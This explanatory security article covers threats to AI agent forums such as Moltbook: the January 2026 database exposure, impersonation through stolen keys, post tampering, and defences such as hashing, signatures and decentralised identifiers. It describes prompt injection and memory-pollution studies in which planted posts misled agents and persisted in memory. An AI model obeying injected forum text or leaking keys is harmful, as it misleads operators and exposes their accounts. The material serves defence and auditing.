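# Security threats to AI agent social platforms: impersonation, content tampering and trust

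## How AI agent social platforms work and who can write to them

An AI agent social platform is an internet forum whose members are AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting a message or running a command on a computer. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and gives it instructions. People mostly observe, while the agents post, comment and vote through an application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses to which software sends requests.

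Moltbook is the main documented AI agent social platform. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 with a design borrowed from Reddit. Agents write posts in topic forums called submolts, reply to one another in threads, and vote. Each upvote adds one point to an agent's karma, a public reputation score, and each downvote subtracts one, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Submolt owners and moderators can also pin or feature posts.

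Most of Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own machine, where it can access files and data directly, and it connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. On 10 March 2026, Meta said it was acquiring Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, but did not disclose the terms (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026).

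*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) dates the site's creation to 27 January and counts 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents up to 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that, though the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day. The site has many imitators. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists agent versions of X, Stack Overflow, LinkedIn and Craigslist, and mentions a directory of more than 50 such services.

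### The life of one post

Suppose an operator wants her agent to join Moltbook. She has already described the agent in a few text files, with separate files for its personality, its standing instructions, information about her and perhaps long-term memory. These files stay with her, and Moltbook has no access to them, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). She sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file, a text file of instructions that the agent downloads and follows to register, read the feed, post and comment.

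*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes the sign-up process. The agent registers with a single API request that needs no proof of identity. Its account has an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it act as that account. The agent then sends a claim link to its operator, who confirms the claim by email and by posting from their own X account.

The claim only ties the agent to an outside account that somebody controls. Moltbook does not verify whether a program or a person writes the posts, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) treats this gap as inherent to the design. Many agents are unclaimed. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to an operator as optional, and in June 2026 Moltbook's own counter showed 206,839 human-verified agents out of about 2.9 million registered. After Meta bought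 Moltbook, operators could still sign up only with an X account, DigitalToday reported, and new terms made them fully responsible for what their agents do.

After that the agent waits for its heartbeat, a scheduled routine in which it wakes, reads the platform and decides whether to act. It starts by downloading a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and following the checklist inside, which tells it to look at the feed and perhaps comment or write a new post. When the agent submits a post, Moltbook can respond with a puzzle, a short arithmetic word problem with stray symbols in the text, which language models solve quickly but people find tedious. Under the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents had five minutes to return the answer, and ten failures would suspend the account.

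Other agents find the post on their own heartbeats. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, the median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds. They also found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so an author probably wouldn't notice if somebody changed a post the next day.

### How often agents wake

Accounts of Moltbook give the heartbeat interval as 30 minutes, an hour, or four hours or more. These figures describe separate settings, so they conflict less than they seem to.

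OpenClaw has a scheduler that wakes the agent for any periodic work, including on Moltbook. By default, it wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour if the agent connects to Anthropic's models through an OAuth or token login. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation page lists these defaults as of October 2026, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) recorded the same ones in February. An operator can change the interval or turn the scheduler off.

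Moltbook's skill file adds the condition that an agent should visit only if enough time has passed since its last visit. The threshold was four hours when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied out the file on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It is 30 minutes in the version that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote. The date of the change is uncertain. An agent on default settings would have woken every half hour under either version, but with the four-hour threshold it would have skipped Moltbook on seven of every eight wakes.

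Operators can also ignore both numbers. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* ran every 20 minutes. It is therefore not very surprising that a study by Eziz, summarised in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable four-hour rhythm in actual posts. OpenClaw has since moved recurring checks from the heartbeat to separate scheduled jobs, each with its own interval, which will probably make the timing more varied.

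The interval matters to a defender because it determines how fast an attack can spread. With a 30-minute cycle, a harmful change to a file that every agent downloads could reach most running agents before anyone at the platform had read the first complaint.

### What a reader needs from a post

Authenticity means that a post comes from the account whose name it bears. Impersonation violates authenticity by making a post or message appear to come from an agent that did not send it. For example, someone could steal a well-known agent's key and publish an investment tip under its name.

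Integrity means that a post still reads as its author left it. Tampering is any change to posts, votes or messages, or their deletion, by someone without the right to do it. For example, an intruder could edit the version number in a post that recommends a safe version of a software package, so that it points to a release with a known security hole, and leave the author, date and votes unchanged.

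Provenance is evidence of who produced a piece of content, when, and what has happened to it since. It can be lost without any attack on the platform. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a claim during a heartbeat, saves it to a memory file without noting the source, and later presents it to the operator as its own knowledge. They call this "source laundering".

Availability means that the site and its records are there when somebody needs them. Moltbook went offline for a while at the end of January to fix a security hole in its database.

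Attempts to protect these properties often use two tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that is computed by a public method and changes if the data changes. Someone who recorded a post's hash on Monday can compute it again on Friday to check whether the text has changed, but the hash won't show who changed it or how. The comparison can't be trusted if the Monday hash is stored in the same database as the post, because an intruder can replace both.

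A digital signature is a value that is made with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a single letter of a signed post changes, the check fails, and an intruder without the private key cannot produce a new signature that matches. Only the platform can check an API key, which it does when a post arrives, so everyone else has to trust the platform afterward. Signatures don't protect against a stolen private key, because the thief's signatures pass the same check as the owner's.

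### Five levels of write access

Write access is the ability to create, change or delete data on the platform, whether by permission or through a fault. How much damage a person can do depends on which parts of the platform they can write to.

An ordinary account has the lowest level of access. Its holder can post, comment, vote, follow other agents and create submolts, subject to rate limits and the arithmetic puzzles, but cannot edit anyone else's words or post under another agent's name. An ordinary account can still put any text in front of thousands of agents, and registration is easy enough that one party can hold many accounts.

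A thief with one stolen API key can do all of this in another agent's name, and that agent's karma and followers lend weight to whatever the thief writes. The thief could also silence the agent by deliberately failing the puzzle ten times. The key does not give access to the rest of the site. Thieves do not always need to break in to get a key. Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys and login tokens in Moltbook's public content.

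Moltbook stores its records in Supabase, a hosted service built on the PostgreSQL database. Anyone who can write directly to that database bypasses the API and its rate limits, puzzles and key checks. They can rewrite or delete any post, set vote counts, and insert messages under any name. 404 Media reported an exposure that made this possible on Moltbook in January 2026, and a researcher at the security firm Wiz found that he could pose as any agent and edit any existing post, according to Fortune (2026).

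Someone who controls the instruction files, skill.md or heartbeat.md, changes what agents do, because agents fetch these files in order to follow them, whereas someone who controls the database changes what agents read. Agents download the files from the web server, so a vulnerability in the database does not necessarily expose them, and vice versa. Two days after launch, Willison warned about this mechanism, which he summed up as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours", because it depended on the site's owner staying honest and nobody breaking in.

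There is decent evidence that the files steer agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived snapshots and identified six changes to the instructions. Posts per day halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file in March. General advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. The platform's legitimate owner made these edits, but an intruder who could edit the files could influence agents in the same way. A hostile instruction could also have effects beyond the platform, because an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own personality and memory files, which Moltbook itself cannot edit.

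The platform's staff are authorized to use all of these powers. They can also deploy new code, ban accounts, erase logs and cancel keys. In January, Moltbook reset every agent's key. Staff can override any safeguard they administer, so an outsider needs evidence stored outside their control to check their conduct. Moltbook's staff have worked for Meta since March 2026.

Before that, it was unclear who counted as "staff", because Schlicht had given the job of setting up and running the site to his own AI agent, Clawd Clawderberg. He told NBC News "I have no idea what he's doing", a remark repeated in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*. If an agent with administrator rights also reads the feed, any ordinary account can post text that it will read, which would open a path from the lowest level of access to the highest.

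### Why an altered post matters more when agents read it

An OpenClaw agent can act on a doctored forum post as soon as it reads it. It can edit files, run commands and call other web services, often with nobody watching. By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat in the same session as the operator's own conversations and shows her nothing when the agent decides that nothing needs her attention. A post the agent reads at 3 a.m. may therefore still be in its context when she asks for advice at 9 a.m.

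The best-known way to exploit this is prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's post as text in the same context, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from other content. Newer models resist more of these attempts, but not all.

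A false post can be enough to mislead an agent. Zhang and colleagues built an isolated replica of Moltbook and had OpenClaw agents read misleading posts there during a heartbeat, including some that recommended software versions with known vulnerabilities. They then asked each agent for related advice. When the false post appeared to come from a moderator and all the comments agreed with it, it misled an agent with a "bold" personality in 61% of trials and a "skeptical" one in 17%. Removing the unanimous comments sharply weakened the effect, even when the moderator's name stayed on the post. Access to web search did not reliably prevent agents from being misled.

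The false claims could also persist across sessions. When the user asked the agent to review the session and save useful findings, the false claim entered long-term memory 91% of the time, and in 76% of trials it misled the agent in a new session. Web search reduced the second figure to 42%. When the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, nothing carried over. These results come from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the January version of OpenClaw, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The finding that false claims can pass from the feed into memory and then into the agent's advice is more likely to hold.

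Agreement in the comments persuaded these agents most, which gives tampering with a popular post an advantage over publishing a new false one. A new post starts with no votes or replies, but a rewritten post keeps the approval the original earned. Agents reading the thread then see votes and comments that appear to endorse the false text, though they were given to the original.

Most older posts probably have few readers left to deceive, which limits the damage somewhat. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Pinned posts, top-ranked posts and posts from the last hour need the most protection.

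## Auditing write access: the Moltbook database exposure

An audit of write access establishes who can create, change or delete each kind of data on a platform, which can differ considerably from what the platform's rules allow. In January 2026, Moltbook's rules let an agent post only under its own name and with its own API key, but the site also sent every visitor's browser a second key that gave direct access to the database. Jamieson O'Reilly (spelled Jameson in some reports), an Australian researcher who founded the security firm Dvuln, and Gal Nagli's team at Wiz independently noticed this within days of the launch.

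### When a public database key is safe

Two APIs gave access to Moltbook's Supabase database. Agents used Moltbook's own API, which checked their keys. Supabase also provides one by default, which lets a web page query the database directly from the browser. Because the browser needs the database's address and a "publishable key" to do this, any visitor can find both in the page's code.

Supabase intends this key to be public. It can't work as a password because it identifies the project, not the person making the request. Row-level security protects the data instead, using database rules that decide who may read or change each row. A developer turns it on separately for each table and writes that table's policies. Each policy covers particular commands (read, create, change or delete) and sets a condition, for example that the row belongs to the logged-in user. When a request arrives, PostgreSQL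 tests the rows against the policies for that command and acts only on those that pass. Supabase's *Securing your data* describes the publishable key as safe to expose because the database checks each request against the policies and the user's login token.

With row-level security off, PostgreSQL runs no such test, and anyone with the public key can read and write the whole table. According to the security vendor Unpwned, Supabase creates tables with row-level security off, so they stay open unless the developer turns it on.

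A safe configuration for Moltbook would have been short. Posts are public, so one policy could let anyone read them. No visitor needs to write to the database directly, because agents submit their posts through Moltbook's server. The server could do all the writing with a separate secret key, which Supabase calls the service role key. That key bypasses row-level security, so it must never reach a browser. Row-level security also doesn't protect against bugs in the server's code, so an audit has to cover both direct database access and the server.

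### What O'Reilly and Wiz found

According to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, O'Reilly had already contacted Schlicht about Moltbook's security, and Schlicht had told him "I'm just going to give everything to AI". After a day without another reply, O'Reilly found the database's address and publishable key in the website's code. With these he could read every agent's API key and the codes operators use to claim their agents. He thought Moltbook had either never turned on row-level security for the agents table or had turned it on without writing any policies. The first is more likely, because PostgreSQL returns no rows to an ordinary visitor from a table that has row-level security but no policies. 404 Media saw the list of keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the exposed data to change his Moltbook account.

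Nagli's team took much the same route, which Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes in more detail. Within minutes of browsing the site, they found the key in one of its JavaScript files. They used it to request a few rows from the agents table. The request should have returned an empty list or an error, but it returned the API keys of some of the site's most popular agents.

They then requested tables that did not exist, and the error messages suggested the names of real ones. They found more through GraphQL, another query language Supabase supports, which lets a client request a description of the available data. An auditor who works for the platform does not need to guess, because PostgreSQL's catalogue lists every table and whether it has row-level security enabled.

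Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Moltbook stored the conversations unencrypted, and in some of them agents had shared OpenAI API keys, so the exposure also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk.

Many of the 1.5 million keys probably mattered to nobody. The database listed only about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents, and *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Nagli said he had told his own AI agent to register a million accounts. Reports differ on the number of email addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, while Reuters counted the addresses of more than 6,000 owners, according to NHIMG, a group that tracks breaches of machine credentials. These figures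 fit together reasonably well, since Wiz found 29,631 addresses in a table of people who had signed up for a planned developer product. Adding Reuters' 6,000 owners brings the total to a little over 35,000.

Schlicht said AI had written all of Moltbook's code. Nagli said Wiz had found the same exposure in many other applications built this way (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). Moltbook's imitators should probably run the same checks.

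### What each permission is worth to an attacker

"Write access" covers three permissions, and a platform can close one while leaving the others open. The table shows what an attacker could gain from each, and from read access, on a platform organised like Moltbook.

| Data | Read | Create | Change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent credentials | Copy an API key and post as that agent | Add agents without going through registration | Replace an agent's key with a known one and lock out its operator | Cut an agent off from its account |
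| Posts | Little, since posts are public | Publish under any agent's name, without puzzles or rate limits | Rewrite a trusted post that keeps its votes and replies | Remove a warning or the evidence of an attack |
| Votes | See which agents support what | Push a post up the rankings without any accounts | Turn opposition into support | Bury a popular post |
| Messages | Collect private information and outside API keys | Send a request that seems to come from a trusted agent | Alter the terms or payment address in an earlier message | Hide what two agents agreed |
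| Verification records | Learn who is behind an agent | Make a false account look verified | Attach an agent to a different owner | Strip a real agent of its verified status |

Read and write access are harder to separate for credentials than for other data, because anyone who copies an API key can use it on Moltbook's own API. An auditor should therefore count read access to credentials as write access to everything those credentials control.

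### What the tests demonstrated

Wiz showed that it could read many tables, but it demonstrated only one kind of write, which was editing an existing post. With only the public key, Nagli replaced the post's title and text with a short notice that he was running a disclosure test. Wiz concluded that anyone could edit any post, deface the whole site and plant prompt injections for thousands of agents to read.

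Nagli's test on one post strongly suggests that all posts were writable, because his request carried no login and the database could not have checked whether the post was his. The claim that the key gave write access to every table has weaker support. By the time Nagli tested writing, Moltbook had already closed the tables that held credentials, messages and votes. An intruder could probably have written to them earlier, because the protection they lacked would have blocked both reading and writing, but Wiz reports no attempt to do so. One of those tables listed the site's administrators. If it was writable, an intruder might have been able to add a name to it and gain staff powers.

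Nobody has publicly demonstrated deletion. Moltbook's own team removed Wiz's test post a few hours after it appeared. Nagli had wanted to restore the original text, but the fix had locked him out. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) states that someone with a stolen agent key could edit or delete posts, but it gives no instance of this, and Wiz's edit did not use an agent key. Deletion through the database would probably have worked, because a default Supabase table without row-level security allows deletion as well as editing. An auditor should still record deletion as untested. The difference between deletion and editing matters to anyone who has to check the record later, because a missing post leaves much less to find than an altered one.

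404 Media provided the other demonstration of write access by changing O'Reilly's account. This showed that an outsider could use the exposed data to take over an account, though 404 Media tested it only with O'Reilly's consent.

### Three hours of repairs

Wiz published a timeline of the repair, with all times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer through a direct message on X |
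| 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed agents table |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that it can still modify posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks write access |
| 00:50 | Wiz discovers three more exposed tables: early sign-ups, identity verifications and developer apps |
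| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

Posts stayed editable for 75 minutes after the first fix, from 23:29 to 00:44, because blocking read access had not blocked write access. The first two rounds of fixes dealt mainly with tables that held private data. Posts are public, so a search for leaked private data would have missed the posts table. Once Wiz tried to write to that table, Moltbook fixed the problem in only 13 minutes.

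O'Reilly told 404 Media that two SQL statements would have protected the API keys, and Wiz traced the whole exposure to a single configuration setting. Both descriptions are fair, but the repair was harder than they suggest. A developer has to apply that setting to each table and then write suitable policies. Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes, apparently because nobody had started from a full list of tables.

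### The shutdown and the key reset

Securing the tables stopped anyone from copying more keys, but keys already copied would still work until Moltbook cancelled them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the site's first two weeks, reports that the breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and that Moltbook reset every agent's authentication token when it restarted.

Li's dates do not match that duration. According to the methods section, the shutdown lasted from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February. A shutdown starting at 17:35 that day would have lasted 43 hours and 50 minutes, so the simplest explanation is that the start date in the methods section is one day too early.

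Other evidence favours the later start. Wiz first contacted Moltbook four hours after the supposed shutdown on 31 January, and edited a live post almost three hours after that. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* found that posting peaked on 31 January, at 38,732 posts, which would be odd if the site had closed at 17:35 that day. The shutdown and the reset therefore most likely happened in the first days of February.

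The site may not have gone completely silent. Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. *MoltNet* (2026), another study of the site's agents, lists nine data sets, four of which contain data for that day. Moltbook may have stopped most activity without taking everything down, or some timestamps may be wrong.

Moltbook probably reset all agent API keys. VKTR, a trade publication, also reports the reset, but NHIMG reviewed the coverage and found no source that confirmed it. Li's account says that every operator had to log in again, but it also says that some agents returned quickly because they "required no manual reconfiguration". If that is literally true, some old keys still worked or agents could obtain new ones automatically.

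If the later start is right and the reset came only with the restart, more than 16 hours passed between the last database fix and the shutdown. During that time, a thief could have kept posting with copied keys through Moltbook's ordinary API, despite the database repairs. The table that held the keys also held claim tokens and verification codes. If an operator could get a new key by presenting one of these, a thief could have done the same, so a reset has to replace them as well. Only the owners of the OpenAI keys in private messages could cancel those keys.

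### What is unknown about earlier misuse

The exposure window is the period in which an attacker could have changed the data. For posts, it closed at 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Nobody has published when it opened. If the posts table lacked row-level security from the start, the window opened at launch and lasted between three and five days, depending on which launch date is right.

SiliconANGLE's *AI agent social network Moltbook left millions of credentials publicly exposed* (2026) states that there was no evidence of exploitation before the fix. It appeared on 2 February, the same day as Wiz's findings, so it can't reflect much of an investigation. NHIMG's later review found no public identification of an attacker, and nothing to show whether anyone besides the researchers had downloaded the database in bulk. The review also cites a March TechCrunch report that people had used the exposed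 credentials to impersonate agents, and that some of the alarming viral posts came about this way. TechCrunch's source was Ian Ahl, chief technology officer of the security firm Permiso, who said "you could grab any token you wanted".

Some impersonation therefore probably took place, but its extent is unknown, and there is no public evidence that anyone other than Wiz altered an existing post. That is weak reassurance, because a post edited through the database would have looked like any other, and few authors returned to their threads to notice. Database logs could settle part of the question if Moltbook kept them. They would need to record the command, time and network address of each request, because every visitor's browser used the same public key.

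### Tests to repeat after every fix

Moltbook's repairs show why an auditor should rerun every test after each fix, including those that passed before. The auditor should test with accounts and records created for the audit, and save a copy of each record first, because Nagli was left with a live post he could not restore.

1. List every table again from the database's own catalogue and note which ones have row-level security on. Read the policies too, since a policy that lets everyone do everything leaves a table as open as having none.

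2. Using only the public key, try to read, create, change and delete a test record in every table. Test each permission separately. A table that returns nothing to a reader may still accept new rows.

3. Check each result by looking at the record with administrator rights. PostgreSQL skips rows that a policy excludes without necessarily raising an error, so the response to a blocked change can look like success.

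4. Repeat the attempts from an ordinary account, and then try to alter a record that belongs to a second account. A policy that admits any logged-in user will pass the anonymous test, but it gives little protection on a site where anyone can register.

5. Repeat them through every route to the data, including GraphQL and any stored functions or views that the public can call. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, and in PostgreSQL it can bypass the row-level security of the tables beneath it.

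6. Search the code that the live site sends to browsers for the service role key and other secrets. If one turns up, replace it, because removing it from the page does not help against someone who has already copied it.

7. After a key reset, try an old API key, an old claim token and an old verification code. All three should fail.

8. Confirm that an agent with a valid key can still post, vote and send messages. If a fix breaks normal use, somebody will be tempted to undo it in a hurry, and the audit has to start again.

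## Preventing impersonation of agents

An intruder who can write to a platform's database can post under any agent's name, but most impersonators need much less access. They can steal an agent's API key, take over the claim that ties the agent to its operator, or open an ordinary account and pass it off as the agent's. These methods leave different traces, and a defence against one often doesn't stop the others.

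| Route | What a reader sees | What the platform's logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The agent's real name, karma and history, perhaps with a change of topic or style | Valid requests, perhaps from a new network address or at unusual times |
| Takeover of the ownership claim | The real agent, with a different owner on its profile | A new or changed claim, perhaps followed by a new key |
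| Lookalike account or false statement | A nearly identical name, or a new account that says it belongs to a known agent | An ordinary registration and a valid key |

When someone copies an agent's key, the real agent keeps posting, so its operator has little reason to suspect anything until she reads its profile. The platform has better evidence, because an agent usually wakes on a schedule on one machine, while a thief's requests probably come from another address and outside that schedule. Two machines using one key at the same moment are an especially good sign of theft. But operators also move their agents to new servers and change their schedules, so the platform should ask the operator about an alert before banning the agent.

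Moltbook's exposed tables also held the codes that operators use to claim their agents. A stranger with the code for an unclaimed agent might have tied the agent to their own X account before the operator did. The agent would still have written its own posts, but the stranger would have appeared as its owner. On a platform that lets owners replace keys, the stranger could then have locked the operator out. Claim codes should therefore expire within hours and work only once. A platform should also notify the current owner and wait a day or so before changing an existing claim.

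An impostor might create a lookalike account by replacing a lowercase L in a well-known agent's name with a capital I, or simply claim to be that agent's new account. Better keys don't prevent this, because the impostor logs in as itself. The platform can refuse names that differ from existing ones only in lookalike characters. It can also attach the author's permanent account number and joining date to every post, so that agents can compare more than a name. Since any account can put the word "moderator" in its name, a staff badge should be a separate field that only the platform can set.

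### How often agents leak keys

Agents sometimes publish secrets in their posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched Moltbook posts and comments from 28 January to 5 February. They found 572 strings that matched the pattern of an API key, posted by 101 of 27,269 agents (about one in 270). At least one string had the format of an Anthropic key.

A string that matches the pattern could be a placeholder or a tutorial example rather than a real key. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched nearly ten times as many posts, over a period that includes those nine days, and found only 26 matches for API keys and cloud credentials, 24 of them distinct. The difference probably comes mostly from how broadly each search defined a key, so 572 is better read as an upper estimate for the nine-day search than as a count of leaked keys.

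Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested 12 distinct keys for Amazon's cloud service, GitHub, Google Cloud and Stripe, and none worked. Some were several days old by then, so they may have worked when first posted and been cancelled by their owners before the test. The team could not test another 12 generic API keys, 12 login tokens and 55 passwords because the posts gave too little context. Nobody has therefore confirmed a working key in Moltbook's public posts.

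Neither search shows how many working Moltbook keys agents have posted, the number that matters most for impersonation on the site. Moltbook could find out by comparing the strings in each new post with the keys it has issued. If one matched, it could cancel the key and block the post before anyone read it. This check would produce almost no false alarms. The public leaks look small beside the 1.5 million keys in the open database, but securing the database does not stop them.

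### Protecting keys, from weakest to strongest

Some agent systems don't use credentials to identify agents, so an impersonator has none to steal. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines pipelines in which several agents pass work to one another. The software recognises an agent by its place in the sequence, so any program that answers at that place counts as the agent. In 77 of 147 recorded runs, the study found conditions that would let an attacker substitute another program unnoticed. For example, an agent might repeat a failed call without checking that the same program answered. Nobody had attacked these runs, so the figure counts opportunities for impersonation.

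An API key is a large improvement on that. Its main weakness is that the agent must send the secret itself with every request, and the platform must be able to recognise it.

The easiest improvement is for the platform to store only a hash of each key. When a request arrives, the server hashes the key it contains and looks for the result in its table. Someone who reads the table gets only hashes, which they can't turn back into keys if the keys are long and random. If Moltbook had done this, Wiz would not have found any keys in the agents table that it could use to post.

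Hashing doesn't help when a key leaks from the agent's side, in a post or from the operator's computer. It also doesn't stop an intruder with write access, who can replace a stored hash with the hash of a key they made up. The platform should hash claim codes too, but an attacker can still recover short codes by trying every possibility, which is another reason to let them expire quickly.

Short-lived keys with narrow permissions limit the damage when a key leaks. The agent keeps one long-lived credential and exchanges it for a working key that lasts, say, an hour and permits only posting and commenting. A thief who finds the working key can't read private messages or change the account's settings, and the key stops working within the hour. An hour still leaves time for abuse, because a program that watches the feed for keys can use one immediately. The long-lived credential remains worth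 stealing, so operators should keep it out of anything the language model reads.

OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, already supports keys of this kind. As Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar point out in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026), these keys have a further gap. Each key records what its holder may do but not which agent may do it, so anyone with a copy can use it.

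In the strongest arrangement, the agent signs each post with a private key that only it holds and gives the platform only the public key. Someone who reads the platform's database then cannot get credentials to log in as the agent. An intruder with write access could still replace the public key, so readers who check signatures need a copy of the original key from another source.

The weak point is now the operator's machine, where a prompt injection could get the agent to publish a private key stored in a file. Operators can guard against this by keeping the key in a separate signing program that gives the agent signatures but never the key. An attacker who controls the agent could still get harmful posts signed, but only until the operator regained control.

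### Signing and checking one post

Moltbook authenticates agents with API keys, so this example describes how a forum with signatures could work. An agent called patchwatch wants to recommend a safe version of a software package.

1. When patchwatch registers, it creates a key pair and sends the public key to the platform. The platform replies with a random string, which patchwatch signs. By checking the signature, the platform confirms that patchwatch holds the private key.

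2. To publish a post, the agent's software collects everything the signature should cover. This includes the account number, submolt, title, text and time, the name of the key, and a number that patchwatch has never used before.

3. The software arranges these fields in a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing. Two programs could otherwise write out the same post differently, and the signature would fail even though nothing of substance had changed.

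4. The signing program signs the canonical text, and patchwatch submits the post with its signature.

5. The platform checks the signature against the public key it has on file. It rejects the post if the time is far off or the number has appeared before, which stops anyone from capturing a signed post and submitting it again.

6. Another agent downloads the post. Its software rebuilds the canonical text and checks the signature with patchwatch's public key, which it has saved from an earlier visit or obtained from a source other than the post.

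The signature protects only the fields it covers. Suppose the agent patchwatch signs a comment that reads "Agreed, this version is safe", but the signed fields don't include the number of the post it answers. An intruder could move the comment under a post about a dangerous version, and the signature would still be valid. The author's signature also can't authenticate votes, because other agents cast them.

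Ordinary code has to verify signatures, because a language model can't verify one by reading it. The software should give the result to the agent separately from the post's text, since an attacker can write "signature verified" in any post.

### Rotating and revoking keys

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, which limits how long a thief can use an undetected copy. To rotate its key, patchwatch creates a new key pair and uses the old private key to sign a statement that names the new public key. The platform accepts both keys for a day or two so that other agents have time to learn about the change, then retires the old one. It should keep the retired public key on record because readers need it to check older posts.

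Revocation means cancelling a key before it expires, usually because someone has stolen it. API keys are simpler to revoke than signing keys, because the thief's next request fails once the platform deletes the key from its records. Revoking a signing key raises three further problems.

Someone who steals an agent's signing key can sign a statement naming a new key, just as the operator can. If the platform accepted such statements after a theft, whoever acted first could take the account. The platform should require a different credential to replace a stolen key, such as a recovery key that the operator keeps offline.

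When an agent's signing key is stolen, readers need to know which posts to distrust. The thief can put any date in a signed post, so the time the platform received the post is better evidence, and a record outside the platform is better still. If the operator doesn't know when the key was stolen, the cautious choice is to distrust everything posted since she was last sure the key was safe.

Finally, software that has saved the old public key will accept the thief's posts until it receives notice of the revocation. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the result of an identity check only for a short, fixed period and discarding it as soon as the registry announces a revocation. An agent that checked for revocations at the start of each half-hourly heartbeat would detect one within about 30 minutes.

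### Decentralised identifiers

If agents get each other's public keys from the platform, someone who controls its database can give them false ones. A decentralised identifier (DID) is meant to remove this dependence on the platform. It is a name that the agent derives from its own public key, so no company has to assign it. The name leads to a DID document, which lists the agent's public keys and the addresses where others can reach it. A shared registry, often a blockchain, holds the information needed to find and check these documents. The World Wide Web Consortium published a DID standard in 2022.

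In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues published a proof that DIDs resist impersonation under stated assumptions. They showed that an attacker without the victim's private key has only a negligible chance of making the system accept it as the victim. The proof covers two possible attacks by an agent, AgentY, that wants to pass as another, AgentX.

To impersonate AgentX, AgentY can present AgentX's identifier. The verifier then sends a fresh string to sign, and AgentY must return a signature that matches AgentX's public key. If AgentY could do this with non-negligible probability, anyone could use its method to break the signature scheme. The proof assumes that nobody can break the scheme, even after seeing many genuine signatures.

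AgentY can also present its own identifier and claim to be AgentX. Its signature is valid, but the registry shows that the identifier belongs to AgentY. In their proof, Ramil and colleagues assume that no two agents share an identifier and that nobody can find a second key that produces the same identifier. They also assume that the verifier reads the registry's settled record instead of an old or unconfirmed copy. The settled record is reliable only if fewer than a third of the computers that maintain the registry are faulty or hostile.

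These assumptions are reasonable, and the cryptographic ones are standard. On an agent forum, the assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker lacks the private key. A thief who copies AgentX's key from its operator's computer can present AgentX's identifier and sign the verifier's string, and the registry will confirm that the identifier belongs to AgentX. The impersonation works every time, even if every other assumption holds.

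The framework has other safeguards that might limit the damage, including one that compares an agent's behaviour with its earlier record. In a worked example, AgentX normally responds in about 200 milliseconds, and a rise to 280 triggers an alarm. A thief who ran the same model at a similar speed would probably go undetected, since the system flags only deviations above a set tolerance.

Another safeguard delays large transactions by 64 blockchain blocks, or about 13 minutes, so that the owner can revoke the agent's permission before they go through. In the example, a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has to send it within roughly the first nine minutes. A forum could use such a delay for changes of key or ownership, but it would be awkward for posts, because most discussion on Moltbook happens soon after a post appears.

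DIDs also help only if readers check them. An operator who sees two agents called patchwatch, each with a valid DID, can tell that they are different agents but not which one she has been following. For that, she needs to have saved the DID earlier or find it somewhere she trusts, such as the developer's website.

### Tying an agent to a responsible person

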